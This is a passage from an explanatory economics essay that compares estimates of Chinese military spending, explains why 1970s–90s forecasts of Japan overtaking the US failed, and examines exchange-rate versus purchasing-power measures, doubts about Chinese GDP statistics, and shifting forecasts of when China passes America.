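The best argument for a higher estimate of Chinese spending concerns weapons. Fravel and colleagues justify their equipment rate by noting that advanced weapons need imported engines, chips and machine tools, and that domestic substitutes are expensive to develop. But the World Bank's machinery category covers goods such as computers, motor vehicles and machine tools, not warships or missiles. Johns Hopkins APL argues that many military goods never trade on a market, and that market exchange rates may not suit state-owned arms makers in a centralized economy. If Chinese shipyards and missile factories can build comparable weapons cheaply, a rate of 9.33 understates what Beijing gets for its money.

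Fravel and colleagues accept that other rates are defensible. Converting equipment at the market rate would raise their total to about $491 billion. Using the World Bank's rate for the whole economy, 4.18, for equipment would raise it to about $553 billion, or 42 to 45 percent of comparable American spending. That total is substantially higher than theirs but still well short of $700 billion. Reaching $700 billion would require a very low rate for soldiers, or spending that nobody outside government has found.

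Some Chinese military spending may be hidden. Beaver argues that state companies classed as civilian probably do a great deal of military research, and that China saves money by stealing foreign designs. If he is right about the theft, even a perfect count of Chinese spending would understate the forces China gets for its money.

Fravel and colleagues also checked the highest estimates against the weapons China has. When they wrote, the United States had more than twice as many modern combat aircraft as China and more than twice the naval tonnage. They argue that a country spending nearly as much as America would have more weapons. This is good evidence against the idea that China has spent at that level for decades, but weaker evidence about its current spending, because a fleet is the product of 30 or 40 years of budgets and would not yet fully reflect a recent increase.

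### Newer figures

In August 2024 Fravel and colleagues recalculated the MIT estimate using World Bank prices collected in 2021 instead of 2017, and the total rose only from $471 billion to $474 billion. Equipment had become more expensive in China relative to the United States, while most other things had become slightly cheaper.

The Johns Hopkins figure is further from theirs than it looks, because it is for 2020. China's official budget has grown by about 7 percent a year since then. If actual spending grew at the same pace and relative prices stayed the same, $500 billion in 2020 would be about $650 billion by 2024. The laboratory's finding that China spent 66 percent as much as the United States implies an American total of about $760 billion, which is close to the Pentagon's budget alone. A comparison with the broader American total would give a lower percentage.

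In March 2025 Beijing raised its official military budget by another 7.2 percent, to about 1.78 trillion yuan. If the rest of China's military spending grew at the same rate, Fravel and colleagues' method would put the 2025 total at roughly $510 billion.

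## Why forecasts of Japanese dominance failed

Unlike Soviet output or Chinese military spending, Japan's economy in the 1970s and 1980s was fairly easy to measure, because Japan was an American ally that published detailed economic statistics. Many writers still predicted, wrongly, that its economy would overtake America's. *Where Did Japan Go?* (Lawrence 2018) puts Japan's GDP at 71 percent of America's in 1995, at the market exchange rate. By 2023 it was 15 percent, according to Firstpost, an Indian news site. The forecasters erred in projecting Japan's growth and in converting its output into dollars.

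### What the forecasters predicted

In 1970 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who directed the Hudson Institute, published a book on Japan as an emerging "super-state". NZPA-Reuter's *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power* quotes him as saying he was close to believing that the Japanese had found a way to grow faster than anyone else was likely to. He thought this might well give Japan the world's largest GNP around the turn of the century. The same year, the business consultant James Abegglen wrote in *The Economic Growth of Japan* (Abegglen 1970) that Japan would be the world's most affluent nation by 2000 if its growth continued.

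According to *Japan* (Aliber, 2002), Kahn expected Japan's GNP to quadruple in the 1970s and to reach nearly 16 times its 1970 level by 2000. That implies growth of almost 15 percent a year in the first decade and about 7 percent a year after that. Growth slowed more than he expected. Government figures in *Revisiting the Vogelian Japan as Number One* (Kurihara, 2009) imply that the economy grew by a little under 4 percent a year in the 1980s.

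Ezra Vogel, a Harvard sociologist, published *Japan as Number One: Lessons for America* in 1979. Kurihara argues that Vogel wanted, as the subtitle suggests, to show Americans what they could learn from a successful country. *Japan's Past and the U.S. Future* (Stancil, 2010) instead describes the book as a prediction that Japan would become the world's leading economy.

In an April 1980 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Vogel wrote that Japan's industrial production, already three-quarters of America's, would easily pass it in the mid-1980s if current trends continued. That October, in *Challenge from Japan*, Vogel (1980) agreed with economists who expected Japan to grow two or three times as fast as the United States over the next several years. His forecast that Japan would overtake the United States concerned only industry, and he put Japan's GNP at only about half of America's.

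In the 1980s a group of writers known as the "revisionists" argued that Japan practised a different and more effective kind of capitalism. They included the political scientist Chalmers Johnson, the former US trade negotiator Clyde Prestowitz, and the journalists James Fallows and Karel van Wolferen. According to a 1998 summary by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed them, the revisionists believed that Japan's officials, banks and big companies together steered money into chosen industries and could wait years for a return, while American managers had to satisfy impatient shareholders.

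Prestowitz wrote that by 1987 Japan had replaced the United States as the leader in industry, technology and finance. In 1989 van Wolferen dismissed warnings of a financial crash because he thought Japanese officials and businesses could control the economy in ways that Western ones could not. The Tokyo stock market began to collapse within months.

Eamonn Fingleton, a financial journalist in Tokyo, published *Blindside* in 1995, when Japan was several years into a slump. He argued that the crash had hurt the banks but not the exporters, and that Japan was still on track to overtake the United States by 2000. That date depended on the exchange rate, and he expected the dollar to fall to about 65 yen, according to *Fingleton's 1995 rebuttal of the "basket case Japan" story*, an account on his website. The dollar averaged 94 yen in 1995.

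### How to calculate an overtaking date

An overtaking date depends on how far behind the rival starts and how much faster it grows. Suppose the leader's output is L and grows at a rate g each year, while the rival's output is R and grows at a rate h. The two economies are the same size after t years if R × (1 + h)^t = L × (1 + g)^t. Solving for t gives:

years to overtake = ln(L / R) ÷ ln((1 + h) / (1 + g))

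Here ln is the natural logarithm, and growth rates are decimals, so 6 percent is 0.06. For a rival at 60 percent of the leader's size, ln(L / R) is 0.511. If the rival grows by 6 percent a year and the leader by 3 percent, the denominator is 0.0287, and the rival catches up in about 18 years.

The table gives the number of years for other cases, with the leader growing by 3 percent a year.

| Rival's growth | Starting at 50% of leader | Starting at 60% | Starting at 70% |
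|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| 5% | 36 | 27 | 19 |
| 4% | 72 | 53 | 37 |
| 2.5% | never | never | never |

At 2.5 percent growth, the formula gives a negative number. For a rival 60 percent of the leader's size, the result is about −105, which means the two economies would have been equal 105 years ago at those rates and moving apart since.

The time a rival needs to catch up is a fraction whose denominator is roughly the difference between the two countries' growth rates. When that difference is small, a modest error in either rate moves the projected date by decades. If the leader grows by 3 percent a year and the rival starts at 60 percent of the leader's size, cutting the rival's growth from 6 to 4 percent adds 35 years. Starting at 50 percent instead of 60 adds only six years if the rival grows by 6 percent.

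Kahn's date was consistent with his growth rate. In 1970 Japan's output was about 20 percent of America's. If Japan had grown by 9 percent a year and the United States by 3 percent, Japan would have overtaken the United States in about 28 years, in 1998. If Japan had grown by 4 percent, it would have taken 167 years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predicting Economic Booms in Japan and China*, a review of three books from the late 1980s, calls extending past trends in a straight line a "common and often fatal error".

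Vogel's forecast fails the same test. Japanese industrial production rose by 50 percent in the decade after 1980, according to *Land of the setting sun* (2009), an article in *The Economist*. At that rate, about 4.1 percent a year, and even if American industry had not grown, Japan would have needed seven years to close a gap of a quarter, so it could not have caught up by the mid-1980s.

### The end of catch-up growth

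A country with outdated factories can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already use. Its workers also have little equipment, so each new machine adds a lot to output. Economists call this catch-up growth. This growth slows as the country approaches the technological frontier, the most productive methods in use anywhere, because the country has fewer methods left to copy and depends more on new inventions.

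Stancil finds that Japan's growth was slowing long before the crash of 1990. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, fell from 6.5 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.4 percent a year in the 1970s. Investment fell from about 35 percent of GDP in 1970 to 27 percent in 1985. By 1975 Japan's GDP per person was already more than 70 percent of America's at purchasing power parity, so it had much less left to copy. Other rich countries that reached that level then averaged productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year.

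Japan had only about half as many people as the United States, so matching American output per person would have given it an economy about half the size. For Japan to overtake the United States, the average Japanese person would have had to produce more than twice as much as the average American.

Japanese industry made forecasts of Japanese dominance look more plausible than they were, because foreigners saw Japan's best products, such as its cars and televisions. Vogel calculated that Japan's industrial output per person was already one and a half times America's. But most people in a rich country work in services, where Japan's productivity grew much more slowly. Figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Kurihara reproduces, show that output per worker grew by 6.0 percent a year in Japanese manufacturing from 1976 to 1989, but by only 2.1 percent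 in services.

The end of catch-up growth explains why Japan stopped gaining on the United States, but not why it fell back. A country that has finished catching up should grow about as fast as the leader. But Japan's GDP per person, after rising from 58 percent of America's in 1970 to 86 percent in 1991, fell to 74 percent by 1999, according to a 2000 draft by the economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott.

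### Bad banks or slow productivity?

The usual explanation for the slump of the 1990s is that the financial crisis left banks with heavy losses, so they cut their lending and companies could not borrow to invest. By 1998 the Tokyo stock market was 60 percent below its 1989 peak, and property prices had fallen by as much as 80 percent. The finance ministry put problem loans at 15 percent of GDP, according to the Cato Institute.

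Hayashi and Prescott's *The 1990s in Japan* (2002) rejects that explanation. Companies did borrow much less in the early 1990s, but they paid for investment with retained profits and by selling some of the land and financial assets they had bought with loans before 1990. Small firms, which still depended on banks for outside funding, held cash and securities worth about 40 percent of their capital stock. Regional figures show only a weak link between falling bank loans and falling output or employment.

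The return on capital supports Hayashi and Prescott's view that companies were not short of money for good projects. If they had been, the projects they did pay for should have earned high returns. But the after-tax return on corporate capital fell from about 6 percent in the late 1980s to less than 3 percent in the late 1990s. Hayashi and Prescott do accept that there may have been a credit crunch in 1997 and 1998.

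Their own explanation is that productivity growth collapsed. In slides published by RIETI, a Japanese government-backed research institute, Hayashi breaks down the annual percentage growth of output per person aged 20 to 69.

| Period | Output per person | Productivity | Capital relative to output | Hours worked | Share of people employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1973 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 2.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
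| 1973–1983 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 1983–1991 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1991–2000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

The productivity column includes the extra capital that companies install because of better technology, so it is larger than total factor productivity growth. The figure fell from 3.7 to 0.3 percent, which is more than enough to explain the slump. Shorter hours also contributed. The government revised its labour law in 1988 to encourage a shorter working week, which fell from 44 hours to about 40 by 1993.

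Productivity growth was weak after 1973, strong in the 1980s and weak again in the 1990s, which also doesn't quite fit Stancil's account of a steady decline. As he argues, the bubble may have caused some of the strength in the 1980s, since factories running at full capacity look more productive. But anyone measuring Japan's growth in 1989 had real evidence that it was speeding up.

Hayashi and Prescott show that slow productivity growth was enough to cause the slump, but they do not explain why productivity grew slowly. Banks may still have been part of the cause. If they kept lending to failing companies to avoid admitting losses, money would have been plentiful while better companies lost workers and customers to weaker ones. *Land of the setting sun* quotes the political scientist Steven Vogel, Ezra's son, who blames regulators for being slow to clean up the banks.

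The crisis does not explain why Japan failed to overtake the United States, however. Stancil estimates that without the bubble and the crash, Japan's economy would have been 10 percent larger in 2010 but growing no faster. Japan grew by 4.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1990, when its output was 52 percent of America's. If it had kept up that pace while the United States grew as it did after 1991, Japan would have overtaken it in about 2024, later than the forecasters predicted.

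### A shrinking workforce

Japan's working-age population has also shrunk since the 1990s. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) compares growth in total output with growth in output per working-age adult (aged 15 to 64). The table uses the paper's 2024 revision, which covers 1991 to 2019.

| Annual growth, 1991–2019 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.83% | 2.58% |
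| Working-age adults | −0.54% | 0.91% |
| GDP per working-age adult | 1.39% | 1.65% |
| GDP per hour worked | 1.26% | 1.53% |

US GDP grew 1.75 percentage points a year faster than Japan's, and the difference in working-age population growth accounts for about 1.45 points of that gap. The first version of these estimates started a year earlier, in 1990, and was more favorable to Japan. In that version, GDP grew by 0.93 percent a year in Japan and 2.49 percent in the United States, while GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.44 and 1.56 percent.

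GDP per working-age adult overstates Japan's performance because many Japanese people work past 64. Their output counts in GDP, but they do not count as working-age adults. GDP per hour worked avoids this problem and shows almost the same gap between the two countries.

Demography cannot explain the sudden break in 1991. The working-age population did not peak until 1994, and Hayashi's figures show that growth per adult also collapsed in the 1990s. Japan did better later. Its GDP per working-age adult grew by a total of 31.9 percent from 1998 to 2019, compared with 29.5 percent in the United States. Japan was in a deep recession in 1998, which raises its measured growth from that year, so the two countries probably grew at similar rates.

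*The Causes of Japan's Economic Slowdown* (2021) gives less support to the demographic explanation. It finds that weak investment, slower productivity growth and a shrinking workforce all held Japan back from 2005 to 2015. The productivity slowdown was concentrated in a few industries, including computers, electricity and wholesale trade.

Later forecasters could have foreseen the change in the workforce. Japan's birth rate fell in 1974 below the level needed to maintain its population, and everyone who turned 15 in 1994 was born by 1979. When the revisionists wrote, most of the workers of 2000 were already alive, and only large-scale immigration could have added many more. But their forecasts would have failed even if the workforce had grown. If Japan's working-age population had grown as fast as America's and output per adult had grown at its actual rate, GDP would have risen by about 2.3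 percent a year, still more slowly than America's.

### How the yen inflated Japan's size

Japan seemed closest to overtaking the United States in 1995, five years after the crash. The table combines Lawrence's figures with exchange rates from the Nautilus Institute's *U.S.-Japan Annual Average Exchange Rate* (1994).

| Year | Japan's GDP as a share of America's | Yen per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20% | 360 |
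| 1975 | 31% | 297 |
| 1980 | 39% | 227 |
| 1985 | 32% | 239 |
| 1990 | 52% | 145 |
| 1995 | 71% | 94 |

The yen's rise accounts for the whole increase in Japan's output relative to America's after 1985. Each yen was worth about two and a half times as many dollars in 1995 as in 1985. At the 1985 exchange rate, Japan's output in 1995 would have been less than 30 percent of America's, a slightly smaller share than ten years earlier. That calculation slightly understates Japan's share, because American prices rose faster than Japanese prices over the decade.

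Hayashi and Prescott's figures for GDP per person largely avoid these currency swings. They put Japan at 86 percent of the American level in 1991. Japan had a little under half as many people, so its economy was about 42 percent the size of America's, and by this measure it was never close to overtaking it.

The exchange rate had misled people before. In October 1980 Vogel put Japan's industrial output at two-thirds of America's, using the average rate for 1978. The yen had risen 28 percent against the dollar that year. At the 1977 rate, the same output would have been worth only about 52 percent of America's.

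Fingleton's website describes the exchange rate as his one significant error, but the yen does not fully explain his mistake. The yen averaged about 108 to the dollar in 2000, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Japan*, a table of World Bank figures, puts Japanese output that year at $5.0 trillion. At his rate of 65 yen, it would have been about $8.4 trillion, still well below America's $10.3 trillion. Japan would have needed a rate of about 53 to match American output, which had grown by a third in dollars since 1995, while Japan's had barely grown in yen.

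A weak yen can likewise make Japan look too small. In FRED's figures, Japanese GDP fell from $5.6 trillion in 1995 to $4.4 trillion in 2025. But the dollar bought about 150 yen in 2025, according to FRED's *Japanese Yen to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate*, so in yen the economy had grown by about a quarter. The fall to 15 percent of American output therefore exaggerates Japan's decline, just as the 71 percent figure exaggerated its rise.

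### What the forecasters got right

Kahn expected Japan to become one of the three leading economic powers and to stay far ahead of China. Japan was the world's second-largest economy until 2010, and Fingleton notes that in 2004 its output was still three times China's at market exchange rates. Kahn's forecasts were less accurate outside economics. He thought Japanese attitudes to defence, including nuclear weapons, might change in crucial ways by the mid-1970s, but Japan remained an American ally without nuclear weapons.

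Vogel was right that American manufacturers had something to learn. By his count, Japan made about ten million cars in 1979, roughly as many as the United States, and exported almost five million. He told *The Economist* in 2009 that the United States did learn, particularly in manufacturing, and that Japan's system, built for high growth, had been unable to adapt.

Prestowitz has conceded that he "did not accurately forecast the future of the Japanese economy", but Fingleton has made no such concession. In 2001 Fingleton argued that Japan's strength lay in its exports and in the advanced parts and materials that other countries' factories depended on. He had some good evidence. Japan's current account surpluses, which measure how much more it earns abroad than it spends there, were twice as large in the 1990s as in the 1980s. He had also warned about Japanese banks in 1987, when the revisionists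 still admired the financial system.

But a trade surplus is a poor measure of economic size, because it can grow when a country's people buy less as well as when it sells more abroad, and Japanese households and companies were spending cautiously. Fingleton also argued that falling prices had raised living standards in ways that GDP missed. Statisticians adjust real GDP for price changes, so falling prices should raise it. They may miss some improvements in quality, but probably not enough to hide the growth his argument required. Kirkus Reviews had complained in 1995 that he exaggerated the Japanese challenge so much that he discredited reasonable concerns about it.

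Some who mocked the forecasts overcorrected. In 1998 the Cato Institute wrote of an emerging consensus that the Japanese model had failed, and contrasted that model with record American prosperity. Over the next two decades, output per working-age adult grew about as fast in Japan as in the United States. Vogel's most accurate prediction was about Japan's neighbours. In 1980 he wrote that South Korea and Taiwan were already acquiring industrial capacity in many areas, and that China would begin to expand its exports in the years ahead.

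## Measuring China's economy and predicting when it passes America's

China's economy is 37 percent larger than America's at purchasing power parity (PPP) but about a third smaller at market exchange rates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projects that in 2026 China will produce $43.5 trillion at PPP and the United States $31.8 trillion, according to Brand Spur's *China Leads Global Economy Rankings As Nigeria Emerges Africa’s Biggest Economy* (2026). At the market exchange rate, China produces only about $20.7 trillion, according to Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*.

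Both Chinese figures describe the same output in yuan. They differ because a dollar changed into yuan buys, on average, about 2.1 times as much in China as in the United States.

### Which measure suits which question

PPP is a better measure of living standards than the market exchange rate, because people who earn yuan pay Chinese prices. Chinese output per person in 2021 was $12,613 at the market rate but $20,407 at PPP, just above the world average, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021*.

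The market exchange rate is the better measure of anything China buys or offers abroad, such as imported oil or loans to foreign governments. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, gives the example of Beijing and Washington competing to put a naval base on a Pacific island, where each side's money is worth its value on the currency market. In *China Is Not Yet Number One* (Frankel 2015), he argued that cheap rice and clothes in the Chinese countryside do not make China a larger force in the world economy.

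Weapons made at home are a mixed case, so Fravel and colleagues used a separate conversion rate for each category of military spending.

In September 2026 the economist Paul Krugman argued that PPP is also the right measure of economic power, mainly because exchange rates are unstable. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* also favors PPP for comparing power, because it values a car or a hospital visit at the same price in both countries. Frankel replied that PPP figures are unstable too. By his count, successive price surveys changed China's estimated output by −40, +21, −16 and +5 percent.

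A government that wants to know how much China could lend or import needs to measure its economy at market exchange rates, even if another measure is more stable. Krugman has a point that these rates are unstable, as the yen's effect on Japan's apparent size in 1995 showed, so it may help to average them over several years.

### How a price survey shrank China by 40 percent

The World Bank coordinates the International Comparison Program, which surveys the prices of more than 1,000 goods and services around the world every few years. China took part for the first time in the 2005 round. Until then, statisticians had taken a comparison of Chinese and American prices in 1986 and extended it year by year.

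To extend an old purchasing power parity (PPP) rate, statisticians adjust it for the difference in inflation between the two countries. If they miss a price rise in one year, the error carries into every later estimate made this way. In *The Limits of a Smaller, Poorer China*, Keidel (2007) noted that Beijing had repeatedly raised the prices of food, housing and health care while the World Bank left its conversion basically unchanged.

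The new survey found that Chinese prices averaged 42 percent of American prices, rather than the 26 percent estimated earlier, so it took 3.4 yuan instead of 2.1 to buy what a dollar bought in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *How Large is China's Economy?* (2008) shows that, although China's actual output in 2005 had not changed, the PPP value of its 18.4 trillion yuan fell from $8.8 trillion to $5.3 trillion, or from 71 to 43 percent of American output.

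The change also lowered estimates of world growth. Elekdag and Lall (2008), in *Global Growth Estimates Trimmed After PPP Revisions*, report that the IMF cut its estimate of China's share of world output in 2007 from 15.8 to 10.9 percent. It also cut its estimate of world growth that year from 5.2 to 4.7 percent, mainly because fast-growing China and India now had less weight in the global total.

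Before the revision, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Global Insight, two forecasting firms, expected China to pass the United States at PPP by 2010. Keidel wrote that a US government report had put the date at 2012, and that such reports raised alarm in security circles about the armed forces China could afford. Using the new figure, the Congressional Research Service calculated that China would need about 13 years from 2005 to catch up, even if it grew by 10 percent a year and the United States by 3 percent. With the old figure, the same growth rates give five years, so the revision alone moved the date from 2010 to 2018.

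The correction seems to have gone too far. Surveyors had covered only 11 cities and the countryside around them, where prices may have been above the national average, though the World Bank thought the resulting error could be no more than 5 percent. After the next round of surveys, in 2011, statisticians changed the 2005 rate again, from 3.45 to 2.86 yuan per dollar. That raised China's 2005 output by about a fifth, to roughly $6.4 trillion. If the later rate is right, nearly a third of the 40 percent cut was a mistake.

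The 2011 survey also moved up the date when China was expected to pass the United States. ChinaFile's *Will China’s Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014) reported that China could do so at PPP by the end of 2014, about five years earlier than the IMF had predicted. But the 2017 survey found the two economies almost level in 2017, at $19.6 trillion for China and $19.5 trillion for the United States, according to the Daily Maverick. Asia Times reported that the 2021 survey raised the estimate of China's output again, from 119 to 125 percent of American output in 2022. Whether China passed the United States at PPP in 2014 or in 2017 depends on which survey one uses.

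Chinese officials have not celebrated the PPP results, and their statistics bureau stressed after the 2021 round that these are not official statistics. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2008 that a smaller estimate of China's economy might suit Beijing, because it supported China's claim to be too poor for disruptive reforms such as a change in currency policy. Khrushchev, by contrast, wanted the Soviet Union to look stronger than it was.

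### Why local officials exaggerate growth

Local officials in China have often had a motive to overstate growth, because Beijing has long rewarded those who meet growth targets. Much of the data behind China's GDP comes from local governments. For years the provinces' reported output added up to more than the national total, and the national statistics bureau adjusted the local figures downwards. In December 2025 the *People's Daily* quoted President Xi Jinping telling local officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion, according to *China's Economy* (2025) by Rhodium Group, an American research firm and prominent critic of China's statistics.

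The national bureau's adjustment solves the problem only if it keeps pace with the exaggeration. As with the CIA's Soviet figures, a constant error would leave growth rates right, but a growing one would inflate them.

The national figures also follow the government's targets closely. Official growth in 2025 was 5.0 percent, against a target of "about 5". Rhodium Group (2025) calls the steady pace of about 5 percent a year since 2022 implausible. This steadiness is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether true growth was higher or lower than reported on average.

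### Checking growth from outside

Outside analysts look for measures that rise and fall with output but that officials have less reason or ability to falsify. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he followed electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he did not trust his own province's GDP figures.

Electricity and freight are better guides to heavy industry than to the whole economy. If industry produces 40 percent of output but uses 80 percent of the electricity, and it grows by 2 percent while everything else grows by 8 percent, total output grows by 5.6 percent but electricity use by only 3.2 percent. An analyst who expected the two to match would wrongly accuse the government of exaggerating growth. When heavy industry leads the growth, as it often did in the early 2000s, the same analyst would wrongly conclude that the government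 was understating it.

Satellite images of Chinese cities at night offer a measure of economic activity that local officials cannot alter. In 2017 the economists Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night lights to decide how much weight to give electricity, freight and other indicators in predicting growth. Their results suggested that the economy had grown faster than officially reported, and did not support fears of a collapse in late 2015. Night lights can miss some growth, however, because a software company may add a great deal to output while adding almost nothing to a city's brightness.

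A 2019 Brookings Institution study used tax records and reached the opposite conclusion. Firms that exaggerate their sales pay more tax, so value-added tax data should be harder to inflate than the output that local officials report. The study found that official figures overstated growth by about 2 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2016, which made the economy look about 16 percent too large, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *China Could Outrun the U.S. Next Year. Or Never*. Tom Orlik, an economist at Bloomberg, replied that the official numbers might have become more reliable since then.

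Value-added tax is charged on something close to what GDP measures, so its receipts are a more direct check on growth figures than night-time lights. But receipts also depend on how strictly officials collect the tax. The disagreement between the two studies gives a fair idea of how uncertain China's growth in those years remains.

Other economists estimate China's growth from foreign trade, because its trading partners keep their own records. Yicai Global's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* combines trade data with a survey of private service firms, and its results suggest that growth from 2012 to 2017 was slower than the official rate. But the method fits its estimate to official growth for 2012 to 2023, so the two must roughly agree over the whole period. It can therefore identify unusual years, but not an exaggeration that is the same every year.

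The San Francisco Federal Reserve's tracker of Chinese economic activity has a similar limit because it measures departures from trend. According to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026), the tracker suggests that the official growth figure of 3 percent for 2022, a year of strict pandemic lockdowns, was too high.

### The dispute over 2025

Estimates of China's growth in 2025 differ by up to a factor of two. The IMF (2026) accepted the official 5 percent and called the economy remarkably resilient. Economists at the Bank of Finland put growth about one percentage point lower, and Rhodium estimated 2.5 to 3.0 percent.

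Rhodium added up the components of spending. The table compares its estimates for the whole year with the official figures for the first three quarters, in percentage points of growth. Rhodium worked out the official split between households and government from a household survey.

| Source of growth | Official, January–September | Rhodium, full year |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 2.0 | 1.7 |
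| Government consumption | 0.8 | about 0.4 |
| Investment and net exports | 2.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Total | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

Most of the disagreement is about investment. Rhodium thinks net exports added 1.7 points, which implies investment subtracted about 1 point. Its best evidence is a separate official series on spending on buildings and equipment, which fell 8 percent in the third quarter from a year earlier. The GDP accounts for the same quarter show investment still adding 0.9 points to growth. New housing starts were also more than 75 percent below their 2021 peak.

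The two official series treat land sales, second-hand equipment and inventories differently, though Rhodium doubts that these items can explain so large a gap. The monthly series may also have been inflated in earlier years, which would be a bigger problem for Rhodium's argument. Rhodium acknowledges that this series overstated investment in the past and failed to reflect the property collapse. If local officials stopped padding it in 2025, some of the recorded fall corrected earlier overstatement, and actual investment fell less than the series shows.

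Rhodium also argues that no economy has ever recorded 5 percent real growth through years of persistent deflation. China's deflation had by then lasted ten quarters. The United States in the 1870s is at least a partial counterexample, because prices fell for years while output grew quickly. China's export volume also rose by about 10 percent in 2025. Growth was probably below the official 5 percent, but the case for a figure under 3 percent depends heavily on how far investment fell.

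Rhodium estimates that errors since 2022 have left China's official GDP about 11 percent too high. With that corrected, China's economy would still be about 22 percent larger than America's at purchasing power parity, and America's would still be about 73 percent larger than China's at market exchange rates.

The errors could mislead Beijing as well as outsiders. The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025* points out that a shortfall this large could make it harder for Chinese leaders to judge how urgently they need to act, or how strong their position is in trade talks with Washington.

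### Two decades of overtaking dates

Forecasts of when China's economy will pass that of the United States nearly always use market exchange rates, because China is already ahead at purchasing power parity. The investment bank Goldman Sachs published an early forecast in 2003 for Brazil, Russia, India and China, which it called the BRICs. According to The Independent, the bank expected the BRICs to overtake the largest Western economies in 2039. Goldman Sachs has revised its projections twice, most recently in *The Path to 2075* (Daly and Gedminas, 2022).

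The Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a London consultancy, has changed its date for China passing America more often. Its forecasts appear in *China Will Pass U.S. as No. 1 Economy in 2028* (McIntyre, 2013), Sputnik's *China to Surpass US to Become Largest Economy in 2025* (2014), *U.S. economy to drop to No. 2 earlier due to pandemic* (Burden, 2020), a Commersant report, and Cebr's own *World Economic League Table*. Bloomberg Opinion lists past forecasts from Standard Chartered, a bank, and IHS, a research firm. The newest forecast, from a group called BRICS+ Thinking, appears in Anadolu's *World's largest economies*.

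| Forecast made | Forecaster | Overtaking date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Goldman Sachs | 2039 (BRICs and largest Western economies) | 36 |
| 2010 | Standard Chartered | 2020 | 10 |
| 2011 | Goldman Sachs | about 2025 | 14 |
| 2013 | Cebr | 2028 | 15 |
| 2014 | IHS | 2024 | 10 |
| 2014 | Cebr | 2025 | 11 |
| 2019 | Cebr | 2033 | 14 |
| 2020 | Cebr | 2028 | 8 |
| 2022 | Goldman Sachs | about 2035 | 13 |
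| 2023 | Bloomberg Economics | mid-2040s | about 20 |
| 2023 | Cebr | by 2038 | 15 |
| 2025 | Cebr | by 2045 | 20 |
| 2026 | BRICS+ Thinking | by 2050 | 24 |

Four of the predicted dates have passed, and China's output is still only 65 percent of America's. Forecasters were most optimistic about China after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, when its economy was doing unusually well compared with the West's. In 2020 Cebr brought its date forward by five years because China had weathered the pandemic better than the West, but by 2023 it had moved the date back by more than that.

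Cebr's latest date is also earlier than the one it gave a year before. Cebr attributes the change mainly to a weaker long-term outlook for the United States rather than to improvement in China.

### What moves the date

The overtaking formula uses the current gap between two economies and the difference in their growth rates. For PPP forecasts, real growth is enough. At market exchange rates, how quickly the gap closes also depends on the difference in inflation and any change in the exchange rate.

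Goldman's two sets of growth projections show the first of these. The table gives average annual growth in percent.

| Decade | China, projected in 2011 | China, projected in 2022 | US, projected in 2011 | US, projected in 2022 | Growth gap in 2011 | Growth gap in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 5.4 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 2030s | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2040s | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

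Daly and Gedminas attribute the ten-year delay mainly to the lower growth they now expect from China, and most of the slowdown they project comes from demography. Bloomberg Opinion noted in 2019 that China's workforce was nearly five times the size of America's but would be only a little more than three times as large by 2050. The demographic part of a forecast is fairly reliable, as it was for Japan, because most of the workers of the 2030s have already been born.

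Goldman accurately predicted real growth in the 2010s. It expected 7.5 percent a year for China and 2.2 percent for the United States, and the actual rates were 7.7 and 2.3 percent. But the dollar rose sharply over the decade, so the American economy grew much larger relative to others than Goldman had expected, and its predicted date for China to pass America did not hold.

Prices and exchange rates have mattered even more since then. In late 2022 Daly and Gedminas put China's output at a little under 80 percent of America's, and the IMF projects 65 percent for 2026. The share fell even though China's official real growth was faster than America's throughout, because American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices stagnated or fell, and because the yuan weakened. China's share of world output peaked at 18.5 percent in 2021 and had fallen to 16.6 percent by 2025, according to StatisticsTimes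 (2026).

Daly and Gedminas projected that China's economy would pass America's in 2035, partly because they expected the dollar to lose some of its strength against the yuan over 10 to 15 years. If both economies start from their current sizes and grow at the projected rates from 2026 onwards, while relative prices and the exchange rate stay fixed, China's output peaks at about 76 percent of America's around 2050, and the ratio then falls. For China to pass the United States at that peak, its prices, its currency or both would have to rise by about a third relative to America's.

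The next table shows how the date depends on the assumptions. It starts from the IMF's figures for 2026 and assumes the United States grows by 2 percent a year with 2 percent inflation. The first row assumes Chinese growth of 4 percent, close to the 4.2 percent the IMF projected for 2026. Each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption about China | Year it passes the United States |
|---|---|
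| 4% growth, 2% inflation, steady yuan | 2048 |
| Growth of 5% | 2041 |
| Growth of 3% | 2070 |
| Inflation of 1% | 2071 |
| No inflation | never |
| Yuan rises by 1% a year | 2041 |
| Output is 11% smaller than reported | 2054 |

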